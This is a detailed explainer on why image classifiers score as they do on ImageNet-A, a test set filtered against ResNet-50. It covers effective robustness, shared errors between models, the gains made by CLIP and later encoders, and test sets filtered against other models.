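Here $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ is network $f$'s accuracy on the standard test, $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and $\beta$ gives the baseline, which is the shifted accuracy of ordinary networks with the same standard accuracy. If a network's baseline is 70% and it scores 73% on the shifted test, its effective robustness is 3 points. A network can score high on the shifted test and still have an effective robustness of zero.

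To find $\beta$, Taori and colleagues fitted a line to the accuracies of standard models, those trained only on ImageNet-1K with no special technique for robustness. They first converted each accuracy $p$ to log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, a scale on which a one-point gain near 100% is larger than a one-point gain near 50%. Of the 204 models in their collection, 78 were standard and 30 were trained on substantially more data. Most of the others used a technique intended to make them robust.

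The line fits well on test sets made without a filter model. The share of variation it explains ($r^2$) rounds to 1.00 for ImageNetV2, the repeat of the original ImageNet test, and is 0.95 for ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes. Networks that are more accurate on ImageNet also score higher on both sets, but the gap between their ImageNet score and their score on these sets shrinks slowly. EfficientNet-L2, the most accurate network in the collection at 88.3% on ImageNet, still scored 7.5 points lower on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6-point drop predicted by the baseline.

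### The bend at ResNet-50's accuracy

Taori and colleagues plotted networks' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ImageNet and found that the curve bends upwards at ResNet-50's accuracy, which they call a "knee". Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, regardless of their ImageNet accuracy. Above the knee, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. Because no single line could serve as a baseline, Taori and colleagues fitted one on each side of ResNet-50.

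The 8 points depend on the classes used to measure ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues used the same 200 classes as ImageNet-A. Good networks score around 90% on those, so one point is about a tenth of their remaining errors. The curve rises less steeply when ordinary accuracy is measured on all 1,000 classes, where ResNet-50 scores 76.1%.

Taori and colleagues wrote that the filtering explains most of the bend. The main evidence is that the bend occurs at exactly ResNet-50's accuracy. A filter that removes whatever ResNet-50 gets right would make the pictures start to become easier at that point, while fog, odd backgrounds or misleading textures would not. They also concluded that adversarial filtering does not necessarily create a harder distribution shift. Accuracy initially dropped far more on ImageNet-A than on ImageNetV2, but better networks recovered the loss much faster. They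 noted a similar pattern for SWAG, the filtered test of caption endings.

In *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, Orhan (2019) tested two large ResNeXt-101 networks with the same architecture. One was trained only on ImageNet, and the other was trained on about a billion Instagram pictures with unreliable labels and then on ImageNet. The extra data raised accuracy from 79.3% to 82.2% on ordinary ImageNet and from 10.2% to 45.4% on ImageNet-A. On ImageNetV2, the Instagram version's effective robustness was only about 2 points higher, according to Taori and colleagues' figures.

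Orhan drew nearly the opposite lesson from such gains. Because they far outpaced the gains on ordinary ImageNet, he suggested that ImageNet-A was a more useful measure of further progress. A test on which good networks get widely different scores is useful for telling them apart. But if filtering against ResNet-50 exaggerates differences among networks better than it, a 35-point rise on ImageNet-A doesn't represent ten times as much improvement as a 3-point rise on ordinary ImageNet.

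### How shared failures produce the bend

The two readings are compatible. In fact, the bend would not exist if networks didn't share most of their failures.

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, call a set of models ordered if each model gets right everything that the less accurate ones get right. Suppose that real networks were perfectly ordered, and that a filter kept all the failures of a model A with accuracy $x_A$. Any model no more accurate than A would then score zero on the filtered set. A better model with accuracy $x$ would have fixed $x-x_A$ of the pool, out of the $1-x_A$ that A got wrong, so its score would be

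$$\frac{x-x_A}{1-x_A}.$$

In this calculation, accuracy on the filtered set stays flat until a model's ordinary accuracy reaches A's, then rises steeply. If A is right on 90% of ordinary pictures, each further point of ordinary accuracy adds 10 points on the filtered set, close to the "at least 8" that Taori and colleagues observed. Every model at A's level or below fails on all the filtered pictures, so the same pattern can appear even if the pictures are not peculiar to A.

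If the networks' errors were independent, there would be no bend, because every network except the one used for filtering would score its ordinary accuracy. The low scores of AlexNet and DenseNet-121 show that the failures were widely shared, and the bend shows that the filter set the difficulty at ResNet-50's level.

In the ordered case, the later progress is also real, but the filtered set makes it look larger. A rise from 90% to 94% on the pool appears as a 40-point rise on the filtered set.

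Real networks come fairly close to this order. Mania and Sra compared every pair among 66 ImageNet classifiers. In every pair, the less accurate network was right and the more accurate one wrong on less than 9% of the pictures, and in 76% of pairs this share was below 5%. It was smaller when the two networks differed more in accuracy.

Models likely share these errors because they learn examples in a similar order, as Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) found in *Let's Agree to Agree*. They trained 27 ResNet-50s separately on ImageNet and recorded which pictures each got right at every stage. For most pictures, either nearly all 27 were right or nearly all were wrong throughout training. Across architectures, stronger networks first learned the examples that weaker ones could learn, before learning others. A filter that keeps only the pictures ResNet-50 gets wrong would therefore keep those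 that come later in this order, which weaker networks don't learn either.

AdaBoost, an older method that combines many simple classifiers, learned the same data in a rather different order, so the idea that typical examples are easy for any learner does not fully explain this common order. On some artificial image sets that Hacohen and colleagues built, even networks of the same design had no common order.

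The next table compares the formula's predictions with actual scores. The ordinary accuracies are for all 1,000 classes and come from Taori and colleagues, whose figures differ slightly from Orhan's. The ImageNet-A scores come from Orhan for the Instagram networks and from Hendrycks and colleagues for the rest.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-A score if networks were ordered | Actual ImageNet-A score |
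|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 0% | 1.8% |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 0% | 2.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 0% | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, retrained | about 76.1% | 0% | 2.2% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6% | 6% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 9% | 6.1% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 13% | 10.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 with Instagram data | 82.7% | 27% | 45.4% |
| Largest ResNeXt-101 with Instagram data | 85.4% | 39% | 61.0% |

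The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes that the filter kept all of ResNet-50's failures on ordinary ImageNet pictures. ImageNet-A's candidates came from other websites, and its makers kept only a small, unusual selection of the failures. The formula's predictions are still within about 3 points of the actual score for every network trained on ImageNet alone. Networks slightly more accurate than ResNet-50 score a little lower than predicted, perhaps because the 15% rule removed many narrow failures, the ones a slightly better network is most likely to get right.

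The Instagram networks score far higher than the formula predicts. Their extra data may have made them better at recognizing unusual pictures, with little effect on their ordinary ImageNet scores. It may also have made their mistakes less like those of networks trained only on ImageNet, which would raise their scores on a set of ResNet-50's failures even if they were no better at recognizing images overall. These scores aren't enough to separate the two explanations. Neither ResNeXt-101 was used to filter the images, so the 35-point gap between them can't be simply the result of the filter targeting one and not the other.

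DeiT-tiny, the smallest of the transformers, is the clearest exception to the flat part of the curve. It scored 7.25% on ImageNet-A, although its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet is about 72%, lower than that of ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121. A network with a different design and training recipe could thus gain about 5 points over DenseNet-121 on ImageNet-A without being more accurate on ordinary ImageNet. That gain is small compared with the 28.2% that DeiT-base reached with the same basic design and higher ordinary accuracy.

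## How have later models scored, and what besides the filter explains it?

The best network in the last comparison, trained on Instagram pictures and then on ImageNet, classified 61% of ImageNet-A correctly. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, reached 77.1%. In August 2026 an image encoder from Meta scored 93.2%, above the roughly 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for their graduate students. None of these networks was used to filter the images, so some of the rise is an advantage that any network not used for the filtering would have. But the same networks improved on test sets that nobody filtered against a classifier, which suggests other causes as well.

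### The scores from 2021 to 2026

CLIP has two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. OpenAI trained them together on captioned web pictures, so that a picture and its caption end up with similar lists. To classify a picture, the user writes a sentence such as "a photo of a dragonfly" for each class, and CLIP picks the class whose sentence best matches the picture. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model never trained on the benchmark's labelled pictures. The picture network is called an image encoder, and most models that answer questions about images contain one.

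*Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang et al., 2025) and *MoE-ViE* (Zhang, Dong et al., 2026) report zero-shot scores for the main successors of CLIP.

| Model | Year | ImageNet-A | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, largest version | 2021 | 77.1% | 76.2% | 70.1% | 72.3% |
| CoCa | 2022 | 90.2% | 86.3% | 80.7% | 82.7% |
| EVA-CLIP-18B | 2024 | 87.3% | 83.8% | 77.9% | 82.2% |
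| SigLIP 2, largest version | 2025 | 90.5% | 85.0% | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| Perception Encoder, largest version | 2025 | 92.6% | 85.4% | 80.2% | 88.2% |
| MoE-ViE, largest version | 2026 | 93.2% | 85.1% | 80.0% | 87.0% |

Most of the rise came by 2022, when Google's CoCa scored above 90%. The next four years added 3 points. CoCa's training data included JFT-3B, a private Google collection that Bolya and colleagues suspect is tuned for ImageNet, so calling its score "zero-shot" may be slightly generous.

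Models also have little left to gain on ImageNet-A. MoE-ViE gets about 510 of the 7,500 pictures wrong, and some of those probably have no right answer. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) had volunteers go through the whole set. They threw out 127 pictures that showed objects from several classes or that they couldn't recognise even when they knew the label, including one labelled "ambulance" that contains no ambulance. If all 127 are among the 510, they make up about a quarter of the remaining errors. MoE-ViE leads Perception Encoder by 45 pictures on ImageNet-A and trails it slightly on the other three sets in the table.

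Another way to test an encoder is the linear probe, which leaves the encoder unchanged and trains only a linear classifier on top, using ImageNet's labelled pictures. *DINOv3* (2025) reports linear-probe scores on ImageNet-A of 89.0% for Perception Encoder, 86.9% for DINOv3 and 84.6% for SigLIP 2. The two encoders with both kinds of score do better with the probe than with zero-shot classification on ImageNet (about 89% against 85%), but 4 to 6 points worse on ImageNet-A. Differences in set-up, such as SigLIP 2's larger input pictures in the probe, may explain some of these gaps.

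Models fully trained on ImageNet labels can also score high. Li and colleagues cite an EfficientNet-L2 that reached 83.7% in 2020, a year before CLIP, with the help of a very large set of extra images.

### Equal on ImageNet, 74 points apart on ImageNet-A

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, compares its best model with a ResNet-101 that has the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.2%. It tests both models on five other test sets, including ImageNet-R, which contains art, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings.

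The last column of the table gives a calculated range for how large CLIP's lead would be without the pictures that this ResNet-101 gets right. Removing those pictures would reduce ResNet-101's score to zero. The lower figure assumes that CLIP is right wherever ResNet-101 is right, and the higher figure assumes that their errors are independent.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP | CLIP's lead | Lead after filtering against ResNet-101 |
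|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 | 16 to 70 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 | 47 to 60 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 | 59 to 72 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 | 82 to 89 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 | already filtered |

CLIP's largest lead over ResNet-101 is on ImageNet-A, the only set in the comparison that was filtered against a close relative of ResNet-101. That relative is ResNet-50, which has half as many layers. ResNet-101 scores 2.7%, barely above the 2.17% of a retrained ResNet-50. This result would be expected if the filter lowered ResNet-101's score and had little effect on CLIP's.

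However, the filter can't have produced CLIP's leads of 35 to 51 points on ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. CLIP really is far better than this ResNet-101 at pictures that differ from ImageNet's. In the last column, a filter would widen a 40-point lead on ObjectNet to between 59 and 72 points, and the lead on ImageNet-A is only slightly larger, at 74. This suggests that a real lead of about 40 points in the source pool, plus the filter, would nearly account for the published gap.

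The ImageNetV2 row shows why ImageNet-A alone couldn't have settled the matter. If the two networks' errors were unrelated, filtering the test set against one of them could turn a 6-point lead into a 70-point one.

How exceptional the 74-point gain looks also depends on the scale. CLIP's error rate is 76% lower than ResNet-101's on ImageNet-A and 82% lower on ImageNet-R, so by this measure ImageNet-A doesn't show the largest improvement. On the log-odds scale that Taori and colleagues used, the ImageNet-A gain is by far the largest, nearly twice the gain on ImageNet-R. A starting score close to zero leaves a lot of room for improvement on either scale, but log-odds gives the first few points much more weight.

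ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet's pictures and CLIP didn't, which gives ResNet-101 an advantage on ImageNet, so their tie there doesn't show that they are equally able. To measure how much such training helps, OpenAI's team fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features on the ImageNet training set. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4% on ImageNet and by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2. It fell on the sets that look least like ImageNet, by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A and also on ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch.

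SigLIP-B/16, a small encoder of CLIP's general type, is a third network with the same ImageNet accuracy, scoring 76.2% zero-shot in Bolya and colleagues' comparison. It is within 2 points of CLIP on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, and about 8 points ahead on ImageNet-Sketch. But on ImageNet-A it scores 45.1%, 32 points lower than CLIP. The filter is a poor explanation for that gap, because it targeted neither network and both learned from captioned web pictures. The obvious candidates are size and image resolution, since CLIP's encoder is roughly three times as large and takes pictures 336 pixels wide instead of 224.

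### Broader training data

Unlike ordinary classifiers, CLIP learned from captions instead of class labels, and it trained on a much larger and more varied collection of pictures. *ImageNet-Captions*, which pairs pictures from ImageNet with text, makes it possible to separate the effects of these differences. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) trained CLIP-style models on this collection and ordinary classifiers on the same pictures, then tested both on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

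The two kinds of model followed roughly the same trend on most of the sets, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise finds no effective robustness in models trained on ImageNet-Captions, which typically lose more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets. Captions alone therefore don't explain CLIP's scores, and the most likely explanation is the images it was trained on.

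DINOv3 also supports this. It learned from images without captions or labels, and its linear probe still reaches 86.9% on ImageNet-A.

*DINOv2* (2023) gives linear-probe scores for networks trained on very different datasets, all at the same input resolution. MAE and DINO are vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K without its labels. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP.

| Network | Training pictures | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
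|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | ImageNet-1K | 10.2% | 34.4% | 21.9% |
| DINO | ImageNet-1K | 23.9% | 37.0% | 25.5% |
| OpenCLIP | 2 billion captioned web pictures | 63.8% | 87.8% | 66.4% |

OpenCLIP leads MAE by 54 points on ImageNet-A and 53 on ImageNet-R, and it leads DINO by 40 and 51 points. When the baseline was a ResNet-101, CLIP's gain was 23 points larger on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet-R, but that excess disappears with MAE and DINO as baselines. The excess may therefore have come from ResNet-101's similarity to ResNet-50, the model used to filter ImageNet-A, since neither MAE nor DINO resembles ResNet-50 in design. The comparison is imperfect because the networks differ in size and DINO cuts pictures into unusually small patches, which may help it with small objects.

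So broader data would raise scores on unfiltered sets as well, and by similar amounts. Other factors matter too. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) finds that supervised models, which are trained on class labels, score higher than CLIP on most of seven ImageNet variants, with ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch as the exceptions. It attributes their advantage to fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K, whose classes all seven variants share. OpenAI's experiment with the linear classifier is some evidence against that explanation, at least for ImageNet-A, because the extra training on those classes didn't help there.

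Fine-tuning after a model's main training can also change its score a great deal. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned to resist tiny, deliberate changes to pixels. These versions scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A, lower than standard CLIP. ImageNet-A was not filtered against standard CLIP or the fine-tuned versions, so the fine-tuning must have caused the drop.

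### Test pictures, or pictures like them, in the training data

ImageNet-A's pictures came from public websites, so a training set of billions of web pictures may include some of the same photographs, or others that the same users took of the same animals. Li and colleagues raised this risk for every network trained on extra web data.

If the training data contains exact copies of some test pictures, memorising them can add at most their share of the test set to the score, so 5% overlap adds at most 5 points. Copying could explain a 74-point lead by itself only if about three quarters of ImageNet-A were in the training data. OpenAI's team measured overlap instead of removing it. They ran a duplicate detector over each test set and compared CLIP's accuracy on pictures with and without a near-copy in the training data.

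The training data may also contain many pictures of the same kind as the test pictures, which a duplicate detector would miss. Bolya and colleagues' comparison of Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 at three sizes offers a hint of this. At each size, the two models score within half a point of each other on ImageNet.

| Size | Perception Encoder's lead on iNaturalist species | Lead on ImageNet-A | Lead on ObjectNet |
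|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9.0 | 7.4 | −1.7 |
| Medium | 8.6 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Large | 9.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

Perception Encoder is better than SigLIP 2 at naming species in iNaturalist photographs and on ImageNet-A, which drew many of its animal images from that site. The two score about the same on ObjectNet, which contains household objects. This pattern is consistent with familiarity with wildlife photographs adding a few points on ImageNet-A, but two model families are too few to prove it, and they differ in other ways. For instance, *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a recipe that adds several other training objectives to the matching of pictures and text.

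Training pictures that resemble the test pictures would also raise scores on some unfiltered sets. The web is full of cartoons and drawings, which should help models trained on web images with ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. ObjectNet is a better check because paid workers photographed its objects against specified backgrounds and from specified angles, so a web crawl is much less likely to have picked up near-copies. CLIP scored 40 points higher than ResNet-101 on ObjectNet. Familiar pictures may well explain part of the ImageNet-A gain, but probably not most of it.

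Broader training data is hard to distinguish from data that resembles the test set. A model trained on ten thousand pictures of dragonflies on twigs has learned something about dragonflies, but a test with similar pictures is also easier for it. Separating the two effects requires removing the training images most similar to the test set, retraining the model and measuring how much its accuracy drops.

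### Small objects and busy backgrounds

To find out what makes ImageNet-A difficult, Li and colleagues compared it with ordinary ImageNet. Its objects were often much smaller, its backgrounds more cluttered and its settings stranger, such as a stingray lying on a beach. They then tested a ResNeXt-50 on 100 random ImageNet-A pictures and highlighted the regions behind its predictions. It got 6 right, and in about 70% of its mistakes the highlighted region didn't overlap the object at all.

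They then had ten volunteers draw a box around the object in each picture and gave the networks only the contents of the box.

| Network | Full picture | Object cropped by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.8% | 29.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 34.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7% | 59.6% |

AdvProp is a training method that adds deliberately altered pictures. With a new framing of the pictures, ResNet-50 goes from zero to 25% without any change to the network. The gain doesn't seem to come mainly from giving ResNet-50 a second chance at pictures selected because it failed on them in their original framing. If it did, ResNet-50 should have gained more than models that took no part in the selection, but two such models, ResNeXt-50 and ResNeXt-101, gain 25 and 29 points.

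Cropping removes the background and also enlarges the object, because the network stretches its input to a fixed size. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues fed the crops to ResNet-50 at about the object's size in the full picture, and accuracy was 16.9%. They attribute this result to removing the background, and the remaining 8 points to enlargement. Doubling the size of every input brought the total to 27.0%. The gain was largest for pictures whose object spans a sixteenth to an eighth of the frame, where accuracy rose from 7.6% to 27.5%.

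Such pictures are common in ImageNet-A. By the same measurements, the object spans at most a quarter of the frame in 41% of the set. It spans more than half the frame in 2,140 pictures, and ResNet-50 got only 11.9% of the crops from these right, so for large objects the difficulty mostly comes from how the object appears, such as its pose or a plant in front of it.

A hand-drawn box gives the network information it wouldn't have in a normal test, since the volunteers knew what to look for. Li and colleagues therefore also trained object detectors, which find objects themselves. A detector built on ResNet-50 scored 10.2%, compared with 3.9% for a plain ResNet-50 at the same resolution. With ResNeXt-101, the scores were 22.3% and 7.4%. Better localisation thus helps even without hand-drawn boxes at test time, although the detectors had also trained on boxes drawn around objects in ImageNet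 pictures.

Li and colleagues ran these tests only on ImageNet-A, so they don't show how much cropping would add elsewhere. It should help on any set with small objects and busy scenes, but do little for the close-ups that make up most of ordinary ImageNet. The filter probably made small objects more common by keeping images that ResNet-50 misclassified, so object size and filtering are compatible explanations. A later encoder that handles small objects better has really improved, but this improvement raises its score more on ImageNet-A than it would on an unfiltered sample from the same websites.

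### Input resolution

Most recent encoders use larger input images, which preserve more detail in small objects. The largest Perception Encoder takes images 448 pixels wide, compared with 224 for a standard ResNet-50. But the measured effect of resolution alone is modest. When Li and colleagues raised the input size of four ResNet-type classifiers from 224×224 to 800×600 and trained them further at that size, ImageNet-A accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points.

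Results for newer models are similar. The 336-pixel version of EVA-CLIP-18B scores 1.6 points higher than the 224-pixel version on ImageNet-A and 1.4 points higher on ObjectNet, but the two differ by less than half a point on ImageNet, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Bolya and colleagues added a final 336-pixel stage to the training of a smaller encoder while keeping total computation fixed. Its ImageNet accuracy rose by 0.5 points, and its average over six sets, including ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, rose by 1.4 points.

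Higher resolution raises scores on an unfiltered set about as much as on ImageNet-A, if the unfiltered set also has awkward scenes. It can't account for much of a 74-point gap, though the effect may be larger for a model with a mid-range score than for one already near 90%.

### Dividing up the rise

Some of the later progress clearly has a cause other than the filter, because scores also differ among models the filter wasn't built against. Zhang and colleagues trained two ordinary CLIP-style encoders on the same data, at the same resolution and for the same number of examples. The small one, ViT-B/32, scored 27.8% on ImageNet-A, and the larger ViT-L/16, which also divides images into smaller patches, scored 72.4%. The larger encoder also gained 24 points on ObjectNet, 17 on ImageNet-R, 13 on ImageNetV2 and 12 on ImageNet, so the improvement is real, but it looks roughly twice as big on ImageNet-A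 as on ObjectNet.

The small encoder also gives a rough upper limit on how much a model gains on ImageNet-A from not being the one the test was filtered against. On ImageNet it scores 67.5%, well below ResNet-50. On ObjectNet it scores 50.6%, well above ResNet-101's 32.6%, so part of its 27.8% on ImageNet-A reflects a real advantage on unfamiliar pictures. A web-trained encoder without that advantage on ObjectNet would presumably score lower on ImageNet-A. On that reasoning, not being the target accounts for less than about 28 of the best encoder's 93 points. The limit is loose because the small encoder's coarse patches probably hurt it on small objects, and a network of equal general ability that resolved finer detail might score higher.

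The filter's effect can't be measured by subtracting CLIP's 40-point lead on ObjectNet from its 74-point lead on ImageNet-A, which would leave 34 points. The two sets also differ in their objects, backgrounds and sources, and the filter magnifies real differences. The separate explanations can't be added up either. Newer encoders tend to be larger, process finer detail and be trained on more pictures, and any of these may explain a gain from recognising small objects.

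The missing measurement is the accuracy of ResNet-50 and a modern encoder on a correctly labelled random sample of ImageNet-A's source pool. It would show how much the two models really differ on this kind of picture, and that difference could then be compared with the one on ImageNet-A. The published scores can't replace it, because they leave out the pictures that ResNet-50 got right. Test sets filtered against CLIP offer another way to study the question, since they use a newer model as the filter.

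## What happens when images are selected against a different model?

If ResNet-50 does badly on ImageNet-A partly because it was the filter model, then selecting images against another network should lower that network's score instead. Researchers have since built image sets around the failures of an EfficientNet, of CLIP and of an object detector. How much worse the new target does depends mostly on how strict the selection was.

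### AFLite on ImageNet

Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite, which deletes the most predictable examples, to ImageNet. They trained an EfficientNet-B7 from scratch on a fixed 20% of the training pictures and used its features to filter the rest until 40% of ImageNet remained. The surviving pictures were more varied, and those in the monarch butterfly class included a cocoon.

They then trained eight networks on all of ImageNet, on a random 40% of it, and on the 40% that AFLite kept. For the last column, they also filtered the validation set.

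| Network | Full ImageNet | Random 40% | AFLite's 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.4% | 78.8% | 63.5% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.7% | 78.6% | 62.2% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.7% | 75.1% | 57.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.3% | 69.6% | 50.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 80.6% | 71.0% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.1% | 70.1% | 52.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 68.9% | 50.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 78.4% | 65.9% | 46.9% |

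B7 remained the best network and lost the fewest points, 21 compared with 27 for ResNet-152. If selecting images against B7's features had put B7 at a large disadvantage, the ResNets should have caught up with it.

Having less training data hurts the ResNets more, which explains some of their larger loss, so the random 40% is a fairer starting point. From there, B7 loses 15 points and ResNet-152 loses 18. B5 and B7 are almost level on the random 40%, but B7 leads by 1.3 points after filtering. EfficientNet-B0 starts 0.7 points ahead of ResNet-50 and ends 0.1 ahead, so belonging to the filter model's family hurt it very little.

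This experiment can't detect a penalty that applies only to one particular trained network. The B7 in the table is a retrained copy of the B7 that did the filtering, and that original had seen only a fifth of the training pictures. All eight networks also trained on filtered pictures, so they could learn from the kind of picture they were tested on, whereas ResNet-50 had no such training before it was tested on ImageNet-A. AFLite also filters loosely enough that even the original B7 would not have scored zero.

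All eight networks also learned from ImageNet alone, and such networks share most of their failures. The result is therefore good evidence that B7's design suffered no large penalty relative to ResNets, but it provides little evidence of how a network trained on other data would compare.

### CounterAnimal: backgrounds that confuse CLIP

CLIP learned from different data, collected from the web. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argued that the usual robustness tests overstate CLIP's robustness. Researchers designed those tests around ImageNet-trained models, so the tests cover the misleading cues that such models learn. CLIP may have learned different misleading cues from its web data, which those tests would miss.

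To look for them, the team downloaded photographs of many kinds of animal from iNaturalist, 300 to 800 of each. They removed unclear pictures by hand, including those where the animal was small or mostly hidden, and labelled the backgrounds of the rest. They then tested a CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on the public web collection LAION-400M, and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the background where accuracy was highest became the easy group, and those with the background where it was lowest became the hard group. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow, but only 70.9% on grass. The finished set, CounterAnimal, contains 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal.

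This selection is much milder than ImageNet-A's because it is by background rather than by individual photograph, so the hard group still contains pictures that the selecting model gets right.

Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to choose the backgrounds. The table shows accuracy on the easy and hard groups of both versions, with the drop in brackets.

| Network and training data | CLIP chose the backgrounds | ResNet-50 chose the backgrounds |
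|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (selecting model, first version) | 67.1 → 37.0 (30.2) | 57.3 → 37.6 (19.7) |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI's data | 69.1 → 45.6 (23.5) | 67.0 → 47.1 (19.8) |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 72.9 → 48.7 (24.2) | 67.4 → 47.6 (19.7) |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels, OpenAI's data | 86.4 → 73.1 (13.2) | 84.1 → 71.6 (12.5) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (selecting model, second version) | 81.4 → 66.1 (15.4) | 80.7 → 53.0 (27.7) |
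| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 81.8 → 68.2 (13.6) | 82.4 → 59.5 (22.9) |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 79.8 → 64.4 (15.5) | 78.3 → 55.4 (22.9) |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.1 → 81.5 (7.7) | 89.9 → 77.2 (12.7) |

The three small CLIP models have nearly identical drops when the backgrounds are selected using ResNet-50. When the first of the three is used instead, its own drop is 6 to 7 points larger than the other two's. This gap is a fairly clean estimate of the extra drop a model has under this mild selection when it is the exact model used to select. Some of the gap may still come from the prompt, the sentence that CLIP compares with each picture, because the selecting model's drop was smaller when the team averaged over 80 prompts instead of using the single one from the selection.

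Sharing training data with the selecting model also increases a model's drop. All 15 ImageNet-trained networks in the comparison have drops 5 to 12 points larger when ResNet-50 is the selecting model. The increase is greatest for ResNet-50 itself, but it is also 7 points for the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/32, which has no convolutional layers. The drops of the larger CLIP models change by less than 3 points. ResNet-101 is therefore not a neutral baseline on a test filtered against ResNet-50, even though it was not used in the filtering.

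CLIP's lead over ResNets changes with the model used to select the images. On CounterAnimal's hard group, the 336-pixel CLIP leads ResNet-101 by 12 points when the images are selected with ResNet-50, and by 5 points when they are selected with the small CLIP. On ImageNet-A, the same CLIP led a ResNet-101 by 74 points. A ResNet-50 was also used to select those images, so most of the difference between 74 and 12 can't be due to the selecting model. It must come from ImageNet-A's stricter filter and from the pictures themselves. For example, CounterAnimal leaves out small and hidden animals, which are common in ImageNet-A.

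ImageNet-trained models lose less accuracy on average than CLIP between CounterAnimal's easy and hard groups, and Wang and colleagues conclude that they are more robust to the cues in the dataset. But those models also trained on the exact class labels in the test, which raises their scores on the easy group. Among models with similar easy scores, the gap is smaller and sometimes vanishes. A CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on OpenAI's data scores 73.1% on the easy group and 56.6% on the hard group, while VGG-11, an old convolutional network trained on ImageNet, scores 73.4% and 56.1%. At about 85% on the easy group, an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 beats OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 by 5 points on the hard group. CLIP therefore loses most of its advantage on CounterAnimal, without ImageNet-trained models gaining a comparable one.

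The hard backgrounds differ between the two versions for many animals. For ostriches, CLIP's worst background was water and ResNet-50's was rock. For vultures, both models did worst with trees. Wang and colleagues attribute CLIP's failures to backgrounds that are rare in its training data. They retrieved 100 pictures of ostriches from LAION-5B, a larger web collection, and counted 30 on bare ground and none on water. The pattern doesn't hold for every animal, since ptarmigans appeared on grass, their hard background, slightly more often than on snow.

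Others doubt that backgrounds explain the whole drop. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes many of the errors to viewpoint, the animal's size in the picture and confusion between similar classes. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that misleading backgrounds alone can't explain the gap for some CLIP models. These objections weaken conclusions about CLIP drawn from CounterAnimal more than conclusions about selection, because changing the selecting model changed which networks had the larger drops, regardless of why the pictures were hard.

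A different kind of test favours CLIP. *From What to How* (2025) examined CLIP's internal components and found more than 220 cases where CLIP made a confident prediction based on something other than the object. Even so, CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers. It did much worse with ambiguous names, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and with text in images.

### Pictures that fooled an object detector

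An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. In *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) built a counterpart to ImageNet-A for detectors, using EfficientDet-D7 as the filter model. They ran the model on about 1.9 million photographs and looked for errors made with more than 80% confidence, either a wrong name or a box that matched no labelled object. Of these photographs, 43,860 had at least one such error. Annotators then kept the 7,934 in which the model was really wrong and the object was easy to recognise.

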